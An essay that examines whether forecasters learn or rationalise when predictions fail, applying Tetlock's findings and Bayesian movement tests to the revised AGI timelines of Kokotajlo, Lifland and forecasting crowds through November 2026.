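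For some questions, Tetlock also measured how much the experts learned. He asked each expert how confident she was in her own view of the situation, how likely each outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if the most influential rival view was correct. When the outcome was known, he asked for her confidence again and compared it with the confidence her earlier answers implied she should have.

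Suppose that an expert is 80% confident in her own view, which gave the actual outcome a 20% chance, while the rival view gave it 60%. Her confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57

or 57%. If she reports 76%, she has moved only 4 of the required 23 points.

Experts who had backed the wrong outcome generally revised their beliefs too little. Tetlock used a questionnaire to divide them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes made more than half of the change that their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs made about a fifth. When he asked experts to recall their original probabilities, they tended to remember giving the actual outcome a better chance than they really had, much as Camping's engineer did.

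He then asked them why they had not changed their minds more, and grouped their answers into seven defences.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast were not met | Reforms would have brought growth, but the government never really carried them out |
| Something from outside interfered | Nobody could have foreseen the crisis that upset the trend |
| It almost happened | Communist hardliners nearly kept control of the Soviet Union in the coup of August 1991 |
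| Only the timing was off | Canada has not broken up yet, but it will |
| Politics is too unpredictable to forecast | A miss shows nothing about my theory |
| It was the right mistake to make | Overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | I said 20%, and this was the one time in five |

The more of these defences an expert used, the less she changed her mind. Any of the seven may be true in a particular case, since history does contain near misses and accidents, and Tetlock did not think them foolish. He became suspicious because experts used them so selectively. Those who had been wrong said they had almost been right, but those who had been right rarely said they had almost been wrong or had been lucky.

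### When is a defence legitimate?

Whether a defence is fair depends largely on what the forecaster said beforehand. The 1995 referendum on independence for Quebec, which Tetlock's experts argued over, is a good test of the defence "it almost happened", because the separatists lost with 49.4% of the vote. Suppose one analyst had expected them to get about 52% and another had expected 40%, and both thought an error of 4 points would be typical (technically, each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points). The first analyst gave a separatist defeat a 31% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the bare result favours the second by about 3 to 1. But a share of 49.4% is about 13 times more likely under the first forecast. "It almost happened" is a good defence here because both analysts had forecast a share of the vote. It would be a much weaker defence for someone who had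 only said that Quebec would leave.

"Only the timing was off" works in the same way. A forecaster who gave 10% to dates after her deadline can point to that 10%, though her score will still be worse. If she gave nothing to later dates, the later date is a new forecast. "Unlikely things sometimes happen" can be said of any single miss, so it can only be checked over many forecasts. If an analyst gives ten independent events a 10% chance each and four of them occur, her probabilities were almost certainly too low, because the chance of four or more occurring would be only about 1.3% if they were right.

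If politics is too unpredictable to forecast, we learn as little from an analyst's successes as from her failures, and her next forecast should be vaguer. An outside shock excuses a miss only if the forecaster would also have declined credit had a shock made her forecast come true. Calling a miss "the right mistake" means that the opposite mistake would have been worse. That may justify buying more missiles than the likely threat requires, but it doesn't justify stating a higher probability than one believes.

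Some people are right to keep defending a theory after a missed prediction, because they already had strong independent grounds for it. Confidence after one failure is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecaster is learning, and so is the survival of the forecaster's group. The following signs are more useful, and outsiders can check most of them, whether the forecaster is a preacher, a political analyst or someone predicting AGI.

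| What to look at | Someone who is learning | Someone who is reinterpreting |
|---|---|---|
| The old forecast | Quotes it as she made it, with its probability | Remembers it as vaguer, or closer to what happened |
| Confidence in the view behind the forecast | Lowers it by roughly what her earlier probabilities require | Gives up the date but not the view, or grows more confident |
| The excuse | Named the condition or the later date beforehand | Thinks of it after the deadline |
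| Successes | Asks whether they were luck | Examines only the misses |
| The new account | Says what would show it to be wrong, and by when | Moves the event somewhere nobody can observe it |
| Direction of the changes | Sometimes makes a revision she dislikes | Always protects the main claim |
| Money and plans | Changes them when the stated probability changes | Acts on a different probability from the one she states |

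No single row is decisive. Miller admitted his mistake about the date but still expected the Second Coming, so he looks like a learner in some rows and not in others. An excuse thought of late can still be true, but it needs support from later events because it hasn't been tested yet.

Most of the table is useless without a record made before the deadline. The engineer believed what he said about his own past, and Tetlock's experts seem to have believed what they said about theirs. The reporter could correct the engineer only because he had kept the transcript, and Tetlock could measure the experts' memory errors only because he had their original numbers.

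## How have AGI forecasts been revised, and for what reasons?

Few AGI forecasters have kept a full record of their past dates, but AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published one in January 2026. It lists the median dates for AGI that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had given over the years, often with the original wording and the reason for the change.

### How a scenario became a date

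In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing their story in early 2024. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the story set in 2027 because moving it by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, and because they all still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

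Lifland described how hard it is to choose the single path that a story has to follow. Suppose a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, yet it has about a two-thirds chance of happening at least once in three years. Lifland and his coauthors tried to choose the most likely outcome on the main questions and accepted that many details were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

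The title showed none of this, although Scott Alexander's post announcing the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

According to AI Futures Project, the newspaper articles of January 2026 contained two mistakes besides confusing modal years with medians. *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Four newspapers also mistook the dates on the website of the group's new forecasting model for Kokotajlo's view, but the model had produced them from Lifland's estimates. The site explained this in a corner of the page, and the group later made Kokotajlo's estimates the default.

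Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. These delays of about two and a half and three and a half years are large, but much smaller than the seven-year delay that some readers still believe in. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median in January "from 2027 to 2034". Kokotajlo had dropped 2027 as his median eleven months before the January revision, and by October he had been moving his forecasts earlier again for half a year.

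### Two forecasters' medians since 2018

Kokotajlo's record begins with two figures that Lifland inferred from old answers on Metaculus.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A forecast of the "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None given |
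| December 2022 | 2027 | He had just joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Modelling by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; slower gains from making models bigger |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Followed the new model of December 2025 |

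The early rows of the table are rough. If Kokotajlo had thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in each year that began without it, a 30% chance by 2040 would have put his median in 2061, and the 40% he gave in 2020 would have put it in 2047. The biggest change in the table, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, is partly due to a switch from AGI to the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer change how things turn out, which could come before AGI. In 2023 he gave a median of 2027 for a third event, AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

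Lifland's record has more reasons in it, including some that are unflattering.

| When | Lifland's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly, but probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
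| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets, but partly time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* model; high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave even earlier dates |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from a new model |
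| January 2026 | Start of 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |

Some of these reasons are evidence about AI. A forecaster who had expected models to score badly on MATH ought to change his mind when they score well. The influence of other people is harder to assess. In 2021 Lifland gave less weight to early dates because he thought the people who predicted them were a biased sample, but three years later he moved towards their views after spending time with them. They may have known more than he did, since many of them work closely with AI, or he may have drifted towards his friends' opinion. He admits that he cannot fully reconstruct why his forecast moved by 12 years between 2022 and 2024, the largest change in his record. Forecasters therefore have reason to record why they changed their forecasts as well as the new dates.

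Lifland and Kokotajlo have worked together since 2024, and Lifland's modelling helped persuade Kokotajlo to move his forecast from 2027 to 2028. Their agreement on a direction is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

### titotal's critique

Much of the change in forecasts in 2025 came from fixes to the forecasting model. The version published with *AI 2027* estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. That method required guesses about how fast the horizons would grow and how long they would need to be for AI to fully automate coding.

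Lifland told AXRP that he gave 45% to steady exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the one before, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

*d* / (1 − *r*)

Like von Foerster's population curve, this one reaches infinity on a specific date. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that full automation requires completing tasks that would take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours). The figures are simplified illustrations.

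| Each doubling takes | Time from one-hour tasks to one-year tasks | Time from one-minute tasks to one-year tasks | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 44 months | 68 months | Never reached |
| 99% as long | 42 months | 63 months | 400 months |
| 90% as long | 27 months | 33 months | 40 months |

Moving from the first row to the last brings the one-year horizon forward by 17 months. It also makes the starting point matter much less. An AI that can only do one-minute tasks is two years behind one that can do one-hour tasks if growth is steady, but six months behind if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

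In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. titotal argued that it had hardly been tested against evidence, and that its authors had chosen the shape of its faster-than-exponential curve arbitrarily, with no data behind it. titotal also objected that they had guessed when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench instead of using the curve they had fitted to past scores, and found that these guesses conflicted with the model's own time horizons. A graph the authors had circulated did not match the model's typical output.

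Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for faster growth, agreed they perhaps should not have used RE-Bench at all, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They rejected the central complaint. Lifland argued that some of the factors that matter most to AGI dates cannot yet be measured, so a model must either guess at them or leave them out, which is also a guess. He called theirs the least bad model available and invited others to build a better one. After corrections, the model's median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, but it still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

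Some readers were unconvinced, and one complained that the technical details looked like free parameters that the forecasters had adjusted until the results fitted what they already believed. Lifland conceded that he had probably done some of this unintentionally, but pointed out that the modelling had also changed his mind and Kokotajlo's.

The disagreement is about how much an argument can establish where data are missing. Lifland reasons that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, when its time horizon will be infinite, so the horizon's growth must speed up at some point. He adds that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, while going from 100-year to 500-year projects takes few. These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend upward if AI ever gets that far, but they do not show that the bend will come in the next few years. Lifland told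 AXRP that his belief in eventual faster growth is not very sensitive to past data, though he gives some weight to fitting them. He set the strength of the effect by first writing down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without looking at the dates that would follow.

Lifland first replied that the critique would not change the authors' overall medians much. He later edited the reply to say that it might, and in July 2025 he moved his own median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

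### Replacing the model, and moving back

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old model had. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the change largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. According to the 80,000 Hours article on that year's forecasts, the old model had also overlooked how improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and this factor alone added one or two years.

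Both authors adjusted the new model's forecasts. In January 2026 Lifland made two changes based on his own judgement. He put the automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model did, and he put AGI about a year and a half earlier because he thought the model left out ways in which AI would speed up chip design and the wider economy.

The direction reversed three months later, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone comes before AGI, so the year-and-a-half shift does not imply an equal shift in the AGI medians in the tables.

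*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasting method again in August. It conceded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a guide, because nobody knows what horizon would amount to automated coding and people disagree strongly about whether horizon growth will speed up. Both problems had been central to the argument over the old model. The update gave most weight instead to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

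The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The number of doublings required is

log₂ ((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

which takes about 21 months and ends in May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The company staff who reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026 would get there by early 2027 if uplift doubled every three and a half months, the rate that the authors derived from the same surveys. Someone who started from an uplift of 1.04 in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest believable figure, and kept his five-month doubling time would have to wait until spring 2030.

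The authors also ran the model on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the authors had chosen the inputs for each method themselves, and they acknowledged that they might have favoured figures that confirmed their existing views. They tried to guard against this by choosing the inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he set his.

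### What crowds and surveys have said

Most people who forecast AGI have no model and publish no reasons, but some websites and surveys have repeatedly asked them similar questions. At the start of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was July 2031, about six and a half years away. By January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, it had moved to November 2033, almost eight years away. By July 2026 it had moved earlier, to October 2032, just over six years away.

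This question requires a system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, do well on examinations and programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. These requirements go beyond office work, and progress in chatbots and coding tools helps with only some of them, so the forecast date may change slowly after news that leads people like Kokotajlo to revise their own dates a great deal.

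The median forecast on Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, has moved later in recent years even as models improved, and by July 2026 it stood at August 2028. The question's wording is probably the reason. A single system must pass a Turing test modelled on a contest that no longer takes place, answer a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. The rules also allow fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. Companies train their models on much of the internet, which contains far more, and they have little to gain from arranging the whole set of tests. Forecasters may well think that AI has had most of these abilities for some time and still expect the question to stay open, and they have to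 move their dates later each year that it does.

In 2020, Lifland gave a median of 2041 for weakly general AI, so the crowd's date of 2028 still looks early compared with that forecast from six years ago. The crowd's date depends partly on what AI can do and partly on whether anyone bothers to certify it, so its recent move to later dates should not count as evidence that AI progress has slowed.

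AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. It asks when machines, without human help, will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The median answer was 2061 among 352 researchers in 2016, about 2060 among 738 in 2022, and 2047 among 2,778 in 2023. In the most recent round, it was 2042.

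In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the expected date for machines to be able to do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years, to 2047, in the 2023 round. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two rounds, although the respondents were mostly different people each time. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the dates themselves. The 2023 round also asked when all *occupations* would become fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they were 69 years apart. Researchers who answer such questions have probably not thought much about either date before.

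The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a still later median date of 2050, against 2047 for superforecasters. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical panellist gave an 80% chance. Someone who accepted both the 2050 median and the 80% figure would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so her unconditional median would be later than 2050. The panel's 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2030 therefore differ in how they define AGI and in whether they exclude the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century, as well as in how fast the forecasters expect AI to improve.

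*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 would have forecast well. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found that his own projections for the end of 2026 had also been too slow.

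### Why forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026

Sentiment in the AI industry reversed twice in the same period. Early in 2025 many people expected AGI soon because of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Sam Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it was probably three to five years away. By the autumn many people had moved their forecasts to later dates, and the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast has described the evidence that persuaded them.

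More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, according to an analysis he credits mainly to Toby Ord. A company can raise the thinking time per question from almost nothing to one minute, but the world does not have enough chips to give everyone's questions a hundred minutes each. The cost of running AI agents had also risen steeply along with METR's time horizons, and in some cases an agent cost about as much per hour as a human engineer.

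The other worry was that reasoning models learn inefficiently. They learn by trial and error, and a model that has written hundreds of pages may get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as the older method of learning to predict text. If so, companies had made a large gain that they could not repeat. People also noticed that models did not learn on the job as a new employee does, and that software engineering is only part of what an AI company has to automate.

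None of this showed that AI had stopped improving. Epoch AI's index of test results had risen about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The forecasters who moved their dates had changed what they expected to happen once the gains from thinking time ran out. The host admitted that he was not confident in the explanation. Companies had run into diminishing returns before and had found something else to scale up each time.

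In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released strong new coding models on the same day, and both companies said the models had helped build themselves. Many people had tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, over the preceding holidays. A Google engineer, whose team had been weighing up designs for one system since the previous year, reported that Claude Code built a similar prototype in an hour.

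Two of the arguments from 2025 had also weakened. Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability was falling by a factor of five to ten a year. For example, OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in late 2024, and matched the result a year later for $11. Ord's figure of a millionth came from limited data on early reasoning models. Other researchers objected that he had measured the wrong benefit, since trial-and-error training let models finish long tasks that older ones never finished, however long they ran.

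Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* identifies a specific mistaken prediction. Its author had expected AI to handle jobs about four times longer than METR's suite suggested on software tasks whose results are easy to check, but he reports that the figure was about 20 times. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, AI could handle only jobs about a half to a third as long as the suite suggested.

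The podcast's host thought opinion had overshot in both directions. He suspected that the models had become useful enough for ordinary workplaces to adopt, which can feel like a burst of progress even if the technology improves steadily. That would justify revising revenue forecasts much more than AGI forecasts.

### November 2026

The largest revision to *AI 2027*'s forecasts came after METR staff spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic from the inside. They reported on 5 November that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

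Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean AI good enough that a company would prefer it, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They gave AGI, in Kokotajlo's sense, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

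Until then, Kokotajlo had put a 50% probability on the superhuman researcher arriving by the end of 2028, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Lifland had moved his median by about three years in less than three months, almost as far as he moved his AGI date in the opposite direction during all of 2025.

The forecasters estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. One way to get this figure is to take 80% of one doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters then made several new estimates of when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

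| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method resembles the updating described earlier for a forecaster who is unsure which theory is right. It uses the model to generate thousands of possible futures and discards those that disagree with the new observation. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, because the remaining futures accelerated more gradually. The four methods support one another less than four independent methods would, because most of them rely on figures from a single company.

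Outsiders cannot check the most important of those figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the key evidence in METR's report, saying that publication could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. The estimate also relies on tests that are more clearly specified than real research.

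People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about how much it should change a date for AGI. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later came to think that people were "updating too quickly" (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. Many people who expect AGI late accept that AI may soon automate its own research, but doubt that AGI would follow soon after, because AI may need data about the rest of the world that it cannot collect quickly. METR found no evidence about this. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers made faster progress partly because they had more computing power for experiments.

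Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, instead used records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, which suggest that AI can manage much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, which has not published data of that quality, so his figures and METR's describe different companies and could both be right.

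The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that anyone who changed their mind because of METR's result should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. He also worried that some people were now treating 2027 as the expected date, when he put the chance of a superhuman researcher that year a little below 50%. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that METR's own team had not foreseen the result. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

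Forecasters had some reason to wait, since METR's estimate came from people outside the company who had seen its internal data. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the flaw that made their model treat such a speed-up as so unlikely. They tried changing its inputs and structure and found several possible flaws, but no firm answer.

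## Do the revisions look like Bayesian learning or like rationalisation?

In November 2026, Tadepalli accused forecasters of moving too quickly, and Mowshowitz accused them of moving too late. People can't decide between the two directly because they disagree about how strong METR's evidence was. But economists have found two ways to check a series of revisions without judging the evidence behind it. Both follow from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a rational forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later.

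### Does one revision predict the next?

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus studied repeated forecasts of the same event as it approaches, such as next year's oil price. If a forecaster uses everything she knows each time, only news will change her forecast, and her earlier revisions can't be used to predict that news. Her revisions should therefore be uncorrelated. If cuts tend to follow cuts, she is probably absorbing news too slowly. If rises tend to follow cuts, she is probably overreacting and then correcting herself.

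Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of them the revisions were positively correlated. Professional forecasters moved in small steps in the same direction when they could have moved further at once. These tests need a lot of data. Nordhaus and Durlauf's *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* used about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982.

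### How far should a belief move?

The other test comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. Ned Augenblick also worked on the experiment that offered money to Harold Camping's followers. He and Matthew Rabin reasoned that someone who keeps changing her mind ought to be learning something, so on average she should also be growing more certain. They measure two quantities for a series of probabilities *p*:

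movement = the sum of the squared changes in *p*

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero when the forecaster is sure either way. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take one revision, from *p* to *q*. A little algebra gives

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

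The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian's *q* equals *p* on average, so the right side averages zero. The same is true of every later revision, so total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average.

Suppose the forecaster who gave a 28% chance to AGI by the end of 2030 learns nothing each year except whether AGI has arrived.

| What happens | Chance she gave it | Her successive probabilities for AGI by the end of 2030 | Movement |
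|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2027 | 4% | 28%, 100% | 0.52 |
| AGI arrives in 2028 | 7% | 28%, 25%, 100% | 0.56 |
| AGI arrives in 2029 | 9% | 28%, 25%, 19%, 100% | 0.66 |
| AGI arrives in 2030 | 8% | 28%, 25%, 19%, 10%, 100% | 0.82 |
| No AGI by the end of 2030 | 72% | 28%, 25%, 19%, 10%, 0% | 0.02 |

The probability-weighted average movement is 0.20, which equals her starting uncertainty, 0.28 × 0.72. In each of the five rows she moves either much more or much less than that. In the most likely case she lowers her estimate every year and ends up certain after very little movement, without having made a mistake.

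Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their growing certainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to do the same on others. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange passed the test almost exactly. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that when ordinary people predicted their own pay, their beliefs moved about five times as much as they should have. Someone forecasting AI whose forecasts moved 20% too much would therefore be no worse than other practised forecasters.

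### The waverer and the slider

Suppose two forecasters both start by giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and then revise as follows.

| Forecaster | Successive probabilities | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waverer | 50%, 40%, 25%, 45%, 50% | 0.075 | 0 |
| The slider | 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The waverer's movement is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.075. She revised her forecast four times and ended up as unsure as she began, which suggests that she overreacted to news. Most of the excess comes from her jump from 25% back to 45%. The slider's movement is 0.03, from three changes of 0.01 each, while her uncertainty fell from 0.25 to 0.16. She became more certain with little movement, and all three changes were cuts, so she may have been adjusting slowly to something she could have recognised earlier. Nordhaus's test would detect the same fault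 in the slider but almost nothing wrong with the waverer, whose revisions show no clear pattern of following or reversing one another.

Neither record proves that the forecaster was learning or rationalising. The one whose probability slid may only have been adjusting for the time that had passed without AGI. If she originally gave a 37.5% chance to AGI arriving during those three years and a 12.5% chance to its arriving between then and the deadline, then after three years without AGI, her probability of AGI by the deadline should be 12.5/62.5, or 20%. By her original forecast, she had a 62.5% chance of following exactly this path without making any mistake.

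The waverer's path could also come from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian at 50% has at most a five in six chance of dropping to 40%, because a smaller chance of a large rise has to balance the likely fall. The same reasoning limits each later step, and multiplying the limits gives at most a one in three chance of the whole path. Repeated wavering is harder to explain this way. A reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* worked out that a Bayesian has at most a 0.5% chance of swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row.

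Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement in a single record would be suspicious. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. The waverer would have to repeat her revisions about 17 times to reach even the lower figure. There is no cut-off for too little movement, because a rational forecaster can become nearly certain through many tiny steps. When researchers pool many records, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a combined movement of at least 3 before trusting the usual statistics. That would take 40 waverers or 100 sliders.

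The test can detect erratic revisions, but it has limits. Its formula gives zero for any revision that starts at exactly 50%, whatever the new figure. Someone who ignores news altogether also passes, because her probabilities match those of a rational person who never heard the news.

### What the published forecasts allow

The longest individual records are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. AI Futures Project published them mostly as median dates, which still show the direction of each revision. From 2018 to January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median earlier four times and then later four times. Lifland moved his earlier five times and then later twice, not counting a final change of a few months. That makes 13 pairs of consecutive revisions, and in 11 of them both revisions went the same way. If the direction of each revision were an independent coin toss, 11 or more of the 13 pairs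 would match about 1% of the time.

This resembles the pattern Nordhaus found among economic forecasters. It is the best statistical evidence of slow adjustment in these two records, but it isn't very strong. The two men work together, so their later revisions aren't independent. Median dates move later as time passes, even without news, which explains part of the 2025 run but not the earlier run in the opposite direction. Some of Kokotajlo's figures also refer to events other than AGI.

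A rational forecaster can also revise in the same direction for years if the world changes gradually and she learns about the change a piece at a time. Economists have noticed this pattern in financial markets, where interest-rate forecasts seem to miss repeatedly in the same direction. One reader of Carlsmith's essay attributes a detailed discussion of the pattern to Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, and describes it as a normal property of Bayesian updating when the underlying trend shifts slowly. If AI progress sped up in the late 2010s and nobody could be sure that it had, we would expect, in hindsight, to see forecasters repeatedly move their dates earlier.

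The Augenblick–Rabin test doesn't work on medians. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however wild, could be almost certain to occur for some rational person. An estimate that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 is suspicious if the answer must be 0 or 1, but not if it could be anything from minus ten billion to plus ten billion. Dates lack the fixed scale that probabilities have. A forecaster could supply one by stating how spread out her distribution is each time or, better, by publishing her whole probability table. The test then works on all the rows together, because their total movement should match the fall in their combined uncertainty.

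The published probabilities for a fixed date are very few:

- Kokotajlo gave human-level machines by 2040 a 30% chance in 2018 and 40% in early 2020.
- Lifland gave advanced AI by 2036 a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. By April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031, so his figure for 2036 must have passed 50%.

All of these revisions move towards 50% or past it, so they count as excess movement, at least until the figures go well beyond 50%. But even if Lifland reached 75%, the total movement would be about 0.3, a tenth of the minimum that Augenblick and Rabin recommend.

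Forecasting sites have much more data, though little of it is about AGI. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, prompted by Scott Alexander's complaint that one forecast about a war had fallen almost every day, compares each day's change with the next across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On most questions a rise tended to be followed by a fall, probably because a few forecasters added random noise. The questions with the most forecasters showed slight momentum from one day to the next, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, and none after two days. This suggests crowds absorb news quickly. But AGI questions stay open for years, and a test of day-to-day changes would not detect a delay of months.

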